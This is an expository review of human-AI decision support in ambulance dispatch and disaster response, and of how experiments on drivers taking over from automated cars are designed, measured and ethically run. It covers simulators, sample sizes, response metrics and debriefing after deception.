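Uncertain travel times may also justify sending two ambulances. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026) compares several dispatch rules for cities with two depots. Under one rule, a second ambulance goes only if the pessimistic travel time for the first exceeds the optimistic time for the second by more than a set margin. With a 3-minute margin, both would go if the first could take as long as 11 minutes and the second as little as 7. Sending both protects the patient from an unexpected traffic jam but leaves fewer ambulances for the next caller.

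### What the dispatcher needs to see

A dispatcher normally sends an ambulance within a minute or two of the call. If software recommends a farther one, the dispatcher needs to see at once what the first patient loses and what the next one gains. In the invented case, with a 55% chance of a second call, the message might read:

For example, a dispatch system might recommend sending Unit 12, which is 6 minutes away, even though Unit 7 is only 4 minutes away. Keeping Unit 7 free would cut the next caller's wait from 10 minutes to 5. Sending Unit 12 is the better choice if the chance of another call is at least 40%, and the system estimates that chance at 55%.

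Advice that shows the facts behind it gives the dispatcher something to check. She can reject it if the caller has just said that the patient has stopped breathing, or if she knows another ambulance is about to leave a nearby hospital. A ranking of 20 ambulances by score would take longer to read and would not show which of these facts mattered.

The message has to be short because the benefit is small. At 55%, sending the farther ambulance reduces the expected total wait by 45 seconds, from 9.5 to 8.75 minutes. That gain is lost if the dispatcher takes 45 seconds longer to decide whether to accept the advice. People in a hurry also tend to accept whatever they see first, so for calls that may be life-threatening, it would be safer to show only the nearest suitable ambulance.

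### What ambulance crews want from AI

*From 911 to Hospital*, published in June 2026, is based on interviews with 25 American emergency clinicians (nine paramedics and 16 emergency medical technicians). The interviews lasted 22 to 63 minutes and covered the clinicians' work, the technology they used and what they would want from AI. The researchers sorted the clinicians' suggestions into 11 kinds of tool and judged, partly from their own expertise, when crews would use each one.

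| Stage of the response | Suggested tools |
|---|---|
| Dispatch call and drive to the scene | Transcribing speech, recording events, double-checking the crew's work |
| Arrival | Transcribing speech, recording events |
| First contact with the patient | Transcribing speech, recording events, protocol reminders |
| Assessment, treatment and drive to the hospital | All except report writing, including dose calculations, help with diagnosis and answers to medical questions |
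| Leaving the scene | Transcribing speech, recording events, protocol reminders, double-checking |
| At the hospital | The same four, plus report writing |
| Afterwards | Double-checking, report writing |

Ten of the 11 tools would be used during assessment and treatment, when crews are busiest. This contradicts the paper's design advice, which states that clinicians rarely envisioned AI at these stages. The researchers asked people to imagine an AI that was 100% accurate, so the table shows which tasks they would like help with, rather than which existing tools they would trust.

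Their objections were based on what they expected AI to be like. Nineteen of the 25 worried about accuracy and invented answers, and 15 about extra mental load or disruption to their work. Thirteen thought AI lacked the judgement and feel for a situation that the job requires. Eleven feared losing their autonomy, including a paramedic who said crews would become "bodies that move other bodies around". Nine asked who would be liable for a mistake, and four thought AI would take too long to use, especially if they had to check its answers elsewhere.

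Several of these objections are about how the tool would work in practice. Crews need their eyes and hands for the patient, but almost all the equipment they already use occupies both. A tool that transcribes speech or records the time of each treatment automatically would demand little attention, while one that requires a medic to type symptoms into a phone would take her eyes off the patient.

The paper compares the crews to Klein's fire commanders, but the comparison is imperfect. Klein's commanders relied on patterns they had learned over decades. Nine clinicians said they fall back on their training under stress, and one preferred to follow protocol, warning that going by instinct leads to mistakes. A protocol is a written sequence that even a new medic can follow. For crews like these, a reminder of the next step may be more useful than a display of cues, especially for a procedure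 they rarely perform, such as giving medication to a child.

### How many disaster studies measured decisions

Researchers have proposed AI tools for many other parts of disaster response. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 studies of tools that classify messages, plan logistics, guide drones or train responders. Many of the reported results measure the software's performance alone, such as 73% accuracy in classifying disaster videos and 85% in choosing types of temporary housing.

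The review does not count the studies that measured what people decided or did, but judging by its descriptions, only four clearly did. One was the experiment by Rastogi and co-workers on predicting students' results, which did not involve disasters. Two tested how explanations or a more transparent AI affected people's decisions. The fourth tested Ajna, an augmented-reality system that lets a team locate people and objects through walls, and found that it reduced the time for search-and-rescue tasks by 15%.

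About five others may also have measured human performance, which would bring the total to nine of the 51 papers, or fewer than one in five. The closest to a real emergency is probably an analysis of human errors with small drones during Hurricane Ian, which the review cites only as an example of damage assessment. The 51 papers also include conceptual papers and other reviews, although the selection criteria excluded purely theoretical work.

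Some of the more impressive results are hard to assess. The review reports that a drone-mapping platform cut decision delays by 25% and improved search efficiency by 40%, but the paper it cites is about AI explanations, judging by its title. The review gives no error rates for this platform or for Ajna, so a faster search could have missed more people.

The review also describes DisasterResponseGPT, a language model that uses disaster-response guidelines to draft several plans within seconds. An officer still has to read the plans and check them against the situation, which would take too long for most of the decisions Klein and colleagues studied.

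Drafted plans might be more useful in slow, unfamiliar emergencies. In one of Klein's cases, a fire at an oil pumping station took a week to contain. The local commanders had never seen anything like it, and made only 6 of their 22 decisions in under a minute, compared with 116 of 134 in the other incidents. They had time to read a plan, but without relevant experience they would have had trouble recognising a bad one. They succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had dealt with similar fires.

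### Missing data, lost connections and several agencies

The information that decision tools depend on often becomes unreliable in an emergency. In the interviews, 19 of the 25 clinicians said details became distorted as they passed from caller to dispatcher to crew. One crew heard that a patient was unresponsive and seconds later received a note about seizures. A tool that displays only the latest report hides this conflict, so it would be better to show both reports with their times and sources.

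Old data can also undermine a recommendation. Suppose the screen shows an ambulance 4 minutes from the caller, but that position is 2 minutes old and the ambulance has been driving away since. It is now 6 minutes away, no closer than the other ambulance in the earlier example. If the display shows the age of each position, the dispatcher can radio the crew to check an old one before relying on it.

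Some disasters cut off communications altogether. Pettet and colleagues developed a method in which each ambulance's onboard computer plans where the ambulance should wait and only occasionally exchanges data with the others. The ambulances can keep working through a partial outage, but each computer has to predict what the other ambulances will do. If the predictions are wrong, two ambulances may cover the same area and leave another empty.

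Seven clinicians worried about unreliable technology, particularly in rural areas. One said that if a tool lost its connection in the field, "no one's ever going to take it out again". *From 911 to Hospital* recommends that protocols and dose calculations work offline, and that a tool state plainly which functions have stopped. Otherwise, if a monitor disconnects, a medic might take the lack of alerts to mean that the patient is stable.

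Working with other agencies is also difficult because police, fire and ambulance services have different procedures and often different information. In one case, a medic in a remote area wanted to call a helicopter for a critical patient but could not speak directly to the paramedic who was on the way. Someone else relayed the medic's findings, and the paramedic, who had not seen the patient, decided against the helicopter. If a connection had been available, a shared view of the patient's vital signs might have helped them agree.

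At the pumping station, fire companies from six small towns had to work together in extreme cold, and the masks they wore for warmth made it hard to tell who was in command. Agencies responding together need some different information on their screens. A police officer closing roads does not need hose pressures, and a fire commander does not need a patient's medical history. But they all need to know who is in charge, which areas are dangerous and which units are on their way, and these messages should look the same on every display.

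## How the experiments are done

Most of the evidence on how drivers respond to urgent takeover requests comes from simulators, because researchers cannot safely watch unsuspecting people in real cars heading for real obstacles. Of the 129 takeover studies in a meta-analysis by Zhang and co-workers, 96% used a simulator, according to de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* Disaster researchers have the same problem, because they cannot cause an earthquake or set fire to an occupied building.

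### What each setting can measure

| Setting | What researchers can measure | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Online vignette (a described or filmed situation) | Choices, from hundreds of people | Nobody has to steer, and a wrong answer harms no one |
| Desktop simulator | Choices and their timing, under identical conditions | Drivers get little sense of speed and feel no movement |
| Moving-base simulator | Steering and braking, with some feeling of acceleration | Drivers know they cannot get hurt |
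| Virtual reality headset | Head movements and actions in a scene that surrounds the person | The headset hides the person's own hands and phone |
| Wizard of Oz car | Reactions to apparent automation on real roads | A human drives, so the car does not make a computer's mistakes |
| Test track | Real steering and braking in a real car | The road is empty and people know they are in a test |
| Recorded real driving | What drivers do on ordinary trips, including crashes | Serious events are rare and no two are alike |
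| Emergency drill | How people move and how teams communicate | People who know it is a drill are not afraid |
| Survey or video from a real disaster | What people did in real danger | Memories fade, and only some people answer or appear on camera |

The main trade-off is between control and realism. In a simulator, every driver can meet the same obstacle at the same moment, which makes it easier to tell what caused a difference between two groups. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a simulator study of takeover requests, describes this as trading external validity (confidence that a result holds elsewhere) for internal validity (confidence about what caused it). Drivers in the study faced no real consequences for crashing, though they reacted fast enough to suggest that they took it seriously.

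Some simulators limit who can take part and what drivers can do. George and colleagues compared two ways of sharing the steering, using a virtual reality headset, and had to exclude anyone who needed spectacles. They also fixed the car's speed and gave drivers no control over the pedals. This isolated the steering, but a driver heading for a motorcycle on a real road would probably brake as well as steer. Most simulators are also mainly visual. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision passengers, points out that they reproduce sound, movement and smell poorly, which matters most to people who cannot see the screen.

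In a Wizard of Oz car, a hidden person drives while the participant believes the car is driving itself. Researchers have hidden the driver behind a large screen or given the participant a steering wheel that does nothing. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), the driver wore a costume shaped like a car seat. A Korean field test, described in *The Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance* (2020), put the driver behind a partition. Staff in a control room heard the passengers' commands and relayed them to the driver by phone. In a survey afterwards, every participant believed the car had been fully autonomous.

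Participants in these studies believe the car is driving itself, but *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) points out that they never experience real automated behaviour, because a human is driving. A careful human driver does not brake for a shadow or overlook a stopped lorry, as software might. The method therefore suits research on trust and comfort better than research on failures.

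Wang and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their study of silent failures by recording an experimenter's simulated drives, including the failures, and playing them back in a moving simulator. All drivers on a given route saw the same failures. But a recording cannot show where the car would have gone after the driver took the wheel.

In disaster research, researchers have the least control in the most realistic settings. Google's survey after the 2025 Turkish earthquake reached tens of thousands of people who had been in danger, but they chose whether to answer. Head cameras on British fire commanders recorded real decisions, but at only 33 incidents. Researchers can use an announced drill to measure how long a building takes to empty or to check whether a control room alerts the right area. They learn little from it about milling, in which people try to confirm a warning before acting,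 because participants already know it is a drill.

### Whether a better simulator changes the result

*Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies. Five used low-fidelity simulators, with a gaming wheel, pedals and ordinary monitors. Eleven used medium-fidelity simulators, with a real or mock-up car and a projected road. Seventeen used high-fidelity simulators, which also move. One study combined two types, and two others did not describe their simulators.

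Soares and colleagues extracted 150 average takeover times and used an algorithm to sort them into four groups by similarity of method. The group with the most low-fidelity simulators had an average takeover time of 1.55 seconds, compared with 2.5 to 3.2 seconds in the other groups. It also had no crashes, though few of its results included a crash rate. They conclude that simple experiments in low-fidelity simulators are associated with faster takeovers and fewer crashes.

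The simulator may have little to do with the fast group's times. In 73% of the group's results, drivers got no takeover request, and only 13% came from experiments that required a second task, so many of these drivers were probably already watching the road. When there was no request, the researchers also started timing when the hazard came into view, so those times measure something slightly different from times that start at a request.

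The fast group is also small. One of the review's tables lists 57 results in it and another lists 15, but only 15 is consistent with the overall average of 2.61 seconds. About nine of the 15 came from low-fidelity simulators, and the other 11 or so low-fidelity results were in the slower groups. A fair test would compare results from two simulators using the same event, request and second task.

How realistic a simulator needs to be probably depends on what the experiment measures. A desktop simulator may be good enough to test whether people understand a symbol. It is less suitable for measuring how hard they brake, because a driver in a fixed seat cannot feel the car slowing down.

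### A person can be surprised only once

The main difficulty in studying rare events is that drivers who have had one emergency in a simulator expect another. The first response is the one that matters most on the road, and each participant can give it only once.

Exposing participants to the same event repeatedly can change an experiment's result. Aust, Engström and Viström (2013), in *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking*, had drivers repeatedly face a car that braked in front of them. The warning's effect on response times depended strongly on how many times the driver had already experienced the event and on how close the car ahead was when it braked.

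Repetition affects other comparisons less. In a related experiment, Engström, Aust and Viström found that drivers released the accelerator much sooner as the event was repeated. A memory task delayed them by 0.18 seconds, and this delay did not change significantly with repetition. Repeated trials can therefore give the right difference between two conditions even when the response times themselves are wrong. The result may differ from the one for warnings because a warning mostly tells drivers what practised drivers already know, while a memory task slows both practised and unpractised drivers.

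Repeating an event may change drivers' steering less than their braking. *Driver behaviour in unexpected critical events and in repeated exposures* compared truck drivers' responses to an unexpected event with their responses to slightly modified repeats. Most features of their steering stayed the same, which the researchers say is generally not true of braking.

Drivers quickly learn how to take over from an automated car. In *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020), 84 people watched a video or practised in virtual reality before driving a simulator. The type of practice affected how fast they responded to the first urgent and the first non-urgent request, but the groups' response times were similar by later requests. The paper cites research suggesting that performance settles after about three takeovers. In *Psychophysiological responses to takeover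 requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020), each driver took over eight times in 20 to 40 minutes of driving. The researchers told drivers that they did not need to watch the road, as in a real Level 3 car, but drivers who get a request every few minutes have good reason to stay ready. An average over all eight takeovers also mostly reflects how practised drivers perform.

Instructions and practice can remove the surprise before the first trial. George and colleagues warned their drivers that the automation might cause collisions. Wang and colleagues had their drivers practise with a failure, and the drivers still missed about one in seven failures. Unprepared drivers would probably miss more. Such preparation is reasonable because people need to know how a display works before researchers can test it, but the results apply to drivers who are expecting trouble.

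Long, uneventful drives help restore some surprise, but they are rare. De Winter and colleagues found a median driving time, including practice, of 36 minutes in the 91 experiments for which they had figures. Participants in such short sessions have little chance to become as bored or drowsy as a commuter might.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose a researcher expects a new display to shorten takeover time by 0.5 seconds, and individual times have a standard deviation of 1 second. She wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at the usual 5% significance level. If one group uses the new display and another uses the old one, the number of people needed in each group is

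n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)² = 2 × 7.84 × 4 ≈ 63

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The study needs about 126 people in all.

If each person uses both displays instead, the researcher can compare people with themselves, so differences between fast and slow drivers matter less. The saving depends on r, the correlation between a person's two times. With r = 0.5, the total number of people needed is

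n = 2 × (1 − r) × 7.84 × 4 ≈ 32

This repeated-measures design needs a quarter as many people, but the second takeover no longer surprises anyone. If the display's average benefit fell to 0.25 seconds because half of the takeovers were expected, this design would also need about 126 people.

Many studies are too small to compare separate groups of people reliably. The studies reviewed by Soares and colleagues had an average of 31 participants. A study with two groups of 16 would have less than a 30% chance of detecting a 0.5-second difference, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1 second. Wang and colleagues calculated that their study, with four groups of 12, had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. A non-significant result from such a study is weak evidence that a display does not work.

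*Repeated Measures Testing of Driver Collision Warning* (2015) describes a design that can measure what the first exposure does to the second. Its 32 participants each drove twice and met a collision threat both times, in four groups of eight:

- no warning in either drive
- a warning in both drives
- no warning, then a warning
- a warning, then no warning

The groups that drove under the same condition twice show how much repetition alone changes the response. Comparing the second drives of people who had different first drives shows whether an earlier warning, or the lack of one, still affects them. But with just eight people per group and a standard deviation of 1 second, a comparison of two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 seconds or more.

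With 126 participants, researchers can use each driver's first takeover as the main result and later takeovers to study learning. If they can recruit only 32, they have to choose between a rough estimate for drivers surprised by their first takeover and a precise one for practised drivers.

### What counts as a response

Researchers use "reaction time" to mean different things. Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*. They found that one study used the term for the time until the driver's hands were on the wheel, and another for the time until the driver began a manoeuvre. Thirty papers measured the time until the automation switched off, and 25 measured the time until the first deliberate manoeuvre.

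The threshold for a manoeuvre also varied, from 0.25 to 10 degrees of steering and from 0.036% to 10% of the brake pedal's travel. This can change which driver appears to respond first. In an invented example, driver A starts to steer 2.0 seconds after the request and turns the wheel at 5 degrees a second, while driver B starts after 2.5 seconds and turns it at 20 degrees a second. Driver A reaches 0.25 degrees first, but driver B reaches 10 degrees first.

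| Steering threshold | Driver A's takeover time | Driver B's takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25° | 2.05 s | 2.51 s |
| 2° | 2.40 s | 2.60 s |
| 10° | 4.00 s | 3.00 s |

Driver A is almost half a second faster by the lowest threshold and a second slower by the highest. A display that helped people steer earlier and more smoothly could therefore appear to slow them down under a high threshold. No threshold avoids every problem, since a low one can count an accidental nudge as a response and a high one can miss a gentle lane change. Researchers can check whether a result depends on the threshold by calculating it with several.

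### Drivers who never respond

A driver who never touches the wheel or pedals has no takeover time, and leaving such drivers out of the average can make a good design look bad. Suppose that without an alarm, 14 of 20 drivers respond after 2 seconds and the other 6 never respond. With an alarm, the same 14 still take 2 seconds, and the other 6 respond after 4. The average rises from 2 to 2.6 seconds, even though the alarm slowed no one and got 6 more drivers to respond.

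| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who respond | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Average time of those who respond | 2.0 s | 2.6 s |
| Share who respond within 5 s | 70% | 100% |

The average response time is 0.6 seconds longer with the alarm, even though the alarm made six more drivers act. Researchers should report both how many people responded before the deadline and how fast they responded. Survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics, can use both kinds of data by treating the response time of a driver who never responded as longer than the trial.

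### Choices, control and awareness

A fast response can still be wrong. To score decisions, researchers have to define the right answer beforehand, as Eriksson and colleagues did by making the left lane either free or occupied, but many real situations have more than one safe answer.

Researchers commonly measure how well drivers control the car by the shortest time to collision, the hardest acceleration and how far the car wanders within its lane. Crashes are the most important outcome, but only eight of the 36 studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed reported how many there were. De Winter and colleagues point out that a driver who takes over late has less time left and so almost inevitably does worse on the other measures. Five measures that all favour a display may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

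Situation awareness is harder to observe. An eye tracker records where a driver looks, but not whether she understands what she sees. On the test track, 21 drivers crashed while looking at the object. Questionnaires ask about understanding directly, but usually after the event, when people know how it turned out. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) used both methods over nine takeovers per person. The two methods fail in different ways, so a result that appears in both is more believable. Researchers can also pause the simulator and ask the driver where the nearby cars are. The answers can be scored as right or wrong, but the pause interrupts the takeover.

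### Whether body signals add anything

Heart rate, sweating, muscle tension and brain activity change from moment to moment, and people cannot easily adjust them to please an experimenter. But these signals are hard to interpret. A faster heartbeat could reflect fear, effort or the movement of grabbing the wheel.

In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) recorded several of these signals in 38 drivers. A wristband measured pulse and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and a forehead sensor used infrared light to track blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Each driver took over control six times in a simulator, when a pedestrian walked into the road or there was a crashed vehicle in the left lane. Before each takeover, the driver had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task.

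The type of hazard had the largest effect on how long drivers took to clear it. With no other task, they needed about 15 seconds from their first control action to clear the pedestrian and about 8.6 seconds to clear the crashed vehicle. Other tasks did not significantly change this time. But the pedestrian always came earlier in the experiment, so practice may explain part of the gap. The two hazards may also have required different manoeuvres, and stopping for a pedestrian can take longer than changing lane. Azimi and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the order and that the hazards differed in several ways.

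The skin and heart measures did not differ significantly between the two hazards in the main analysis, although the drivers' behaviour did. The signals might still explain why some people took longer than others with the same hazard. To test this, researchers would have to predict takeover performance from the context alone, then add the signals and check whether the predictions improved for drivers whose data had not been used to build the model. Without the context-only predictions for comparison, a signal could seem useful only because a pedestrian both alarms drivers and takes longer to avoid.

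Azimi and colleagues tested how the hazard and the task affected each measure separately, so their recommendation that cars combine several body sensors goes beyond their results. Combining sensors in cars would also be difficult in practice. Even in a laboratory, the team had to discard the brain recordings of nine of the 38 drivers.

The simulator recorded speed, steering and pedals only once a second, which is too slow to measure a half-second difference in response. The researchers also counted bursts of braking as short as a tenth of a second, which data at that rate cannot reliably show. They excluded trials in which they found no control action, so the results may leave out the least ready drivers.

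### Checking that the manipulation worked

A manipulation check tests whether an experiment changed what it was supposed to change. The memory task was meant to make drivers busier, but they rated it as less mentally demanding, less effortful and less frustrating than having no task. The drivers may therefore never have had a high mental load, so the small effect of the tasks on driving is poor evidence that such a load does not matter.

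Azimi and colleagues suggest either that watching the automation with nothing else to do is itself demanding, or that drivers neglected the memory task to watch the road. Drivers' scores on the memory task could help tell these explanations apart. Drivers also gave their ratings after the takeover, so they may have been rating the emergency rather than the minutes before it.

The skin measurements are weak evidence that the tasks made drivers calmer. Drivers had fewer bursts of sweating during the tasks, but the number of bursts per minute did not differ significantly, so the counts may have been lower only because the task periods were shorter.

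Other studies need different checks. The robotaxi survey asked whether passengers believed the illusion. Researchers studying time pressure should ask whether participants felt hurried, and those using a hidden warning code should test whether participants had learned it. Researchers have to plan these checks in advance, because dropping participants who failed one can bias the result, just as dropping those who never responded can.

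### An objection to takeover research

De Winter and colleagues argue that much of this research studies a situation that hardly exists, in which the driver takes over at the system's request. In the meta-analysis of 129 studies, 93% of the takeover times were measured after such a request. They contrast this with an analysis of 159,840 disengagements of the automation in American test cars, where the human took over without waiting for the system in three-quarters of cases.

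De Winter and two colleagues also question the usual time budget. At 120 km/h, a 7-second budget requires the car to detect an obstacle 233 metres away, and they ask why a car that can do that does not brake by itself. They suspect that researchers favour budgets of 5 to 7 seconds for convenience, because shorter ones make some participants crash, which leaves unusable data, and longer ones make takeover times vary too much. They add that earlier research on braking had already established many of the findings, such as that distraction slows people down. They are partly criticising their own work, since de Winter co-wrote the meta-analysis and all three admit they took part enthusiastically in this kind of research.

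The comparison with test cars has limited value because safety drivers are trained to step in early, while a Level 3 driver may be reading when the takeover request comes. The system initiated the other quarter of the disengagements, which does not fit the paper's statement that test cars provide no takeover requests in practice.

De Winter and colleagues consider the reply that future cars may issue takeover requests more often. They answer that drivers can rely on requests only if the car never misses one, and that such a car could do all the driving itself. The first point is sound and is why silent failures need study. The second does not follow, because recognising a problem can be much easier than solving it. For example, a car can detect that mud has covered its camera but still be unable to drive without that camera.

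Their argument is strongest for Level 2 and for sudden obstacles. It is weaker for motorway exits and roadworks that are on the car's map, but they point out that the realistic time budget there is 20 seconds or more. The balance of research has been slow to change, and 29 of the 36 studies in the review by Soares and colleagues used requests throughout. Recent experiments by Wang, George and their colleagues begin to fill the gap.

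### Deception, fear and debriefing

People can consent properly only if they know what will happen to them, but telling them about an emergency removes the surprise. Researchers usually describe the general risks, withhold the details and explain everything in a debriefing. Participants also need to know that they can stop at any time. Ethics committees review such plans beforehand. George and colleagues obtained approval, as did Azimi and colleagues.

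In the study with the seat costume, the researchers told cyclists nothing about automation in the first session. Before the second, they said that the car might be driving itself, although a person drove it every time. Researchers have to correct any false beliefs this creates in a debriefing. The robotaxi passengers left convinced that a car had driven itself through a busy city centre, a drive the researchers considered too difficult for the technology of the time. Someone who kept that belief might trust her own car too much. During the debriefing, researchers can also ask whether participants had guessed the trick.

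Robinette and co-workers filled a hallway with artificial smoke so that people would take the emergency seriously. But a person who believes the building is on fire is unlikely to remember that she can withdraw from the study, so the experimenters have to watch for distress and be ready to stop the experiment for her. Simulated collisions can also upset people, particularly those who have been in a real one.

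De Winter and colleagues doubt that an ethics board would allow a typical takeover experiment in a real car without extreme precautions, such as obstacles made from balloons. They ask why manufacturers may sell such cars to the public if the experiment is too dangerous. However, researchers have run similar tests in real cars on a closed track. An experiment also creates an emergency for every participant, whereas a car on the market may seldom cause one. Still, buyers get no debriefing and often know less about the risks than volunteers do.

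Researchers studying public warnings cannot surprise people in the same way. A false earthquake alert sent to a city as an experiment could injure people who never agreed to take part, and might slow their response to a real one. Even a drill meant only for staff can reach the public. In 2018, an officer in Hawaii mistook an unannounced exercise for a real missile attack and sent an alert to the entire state.
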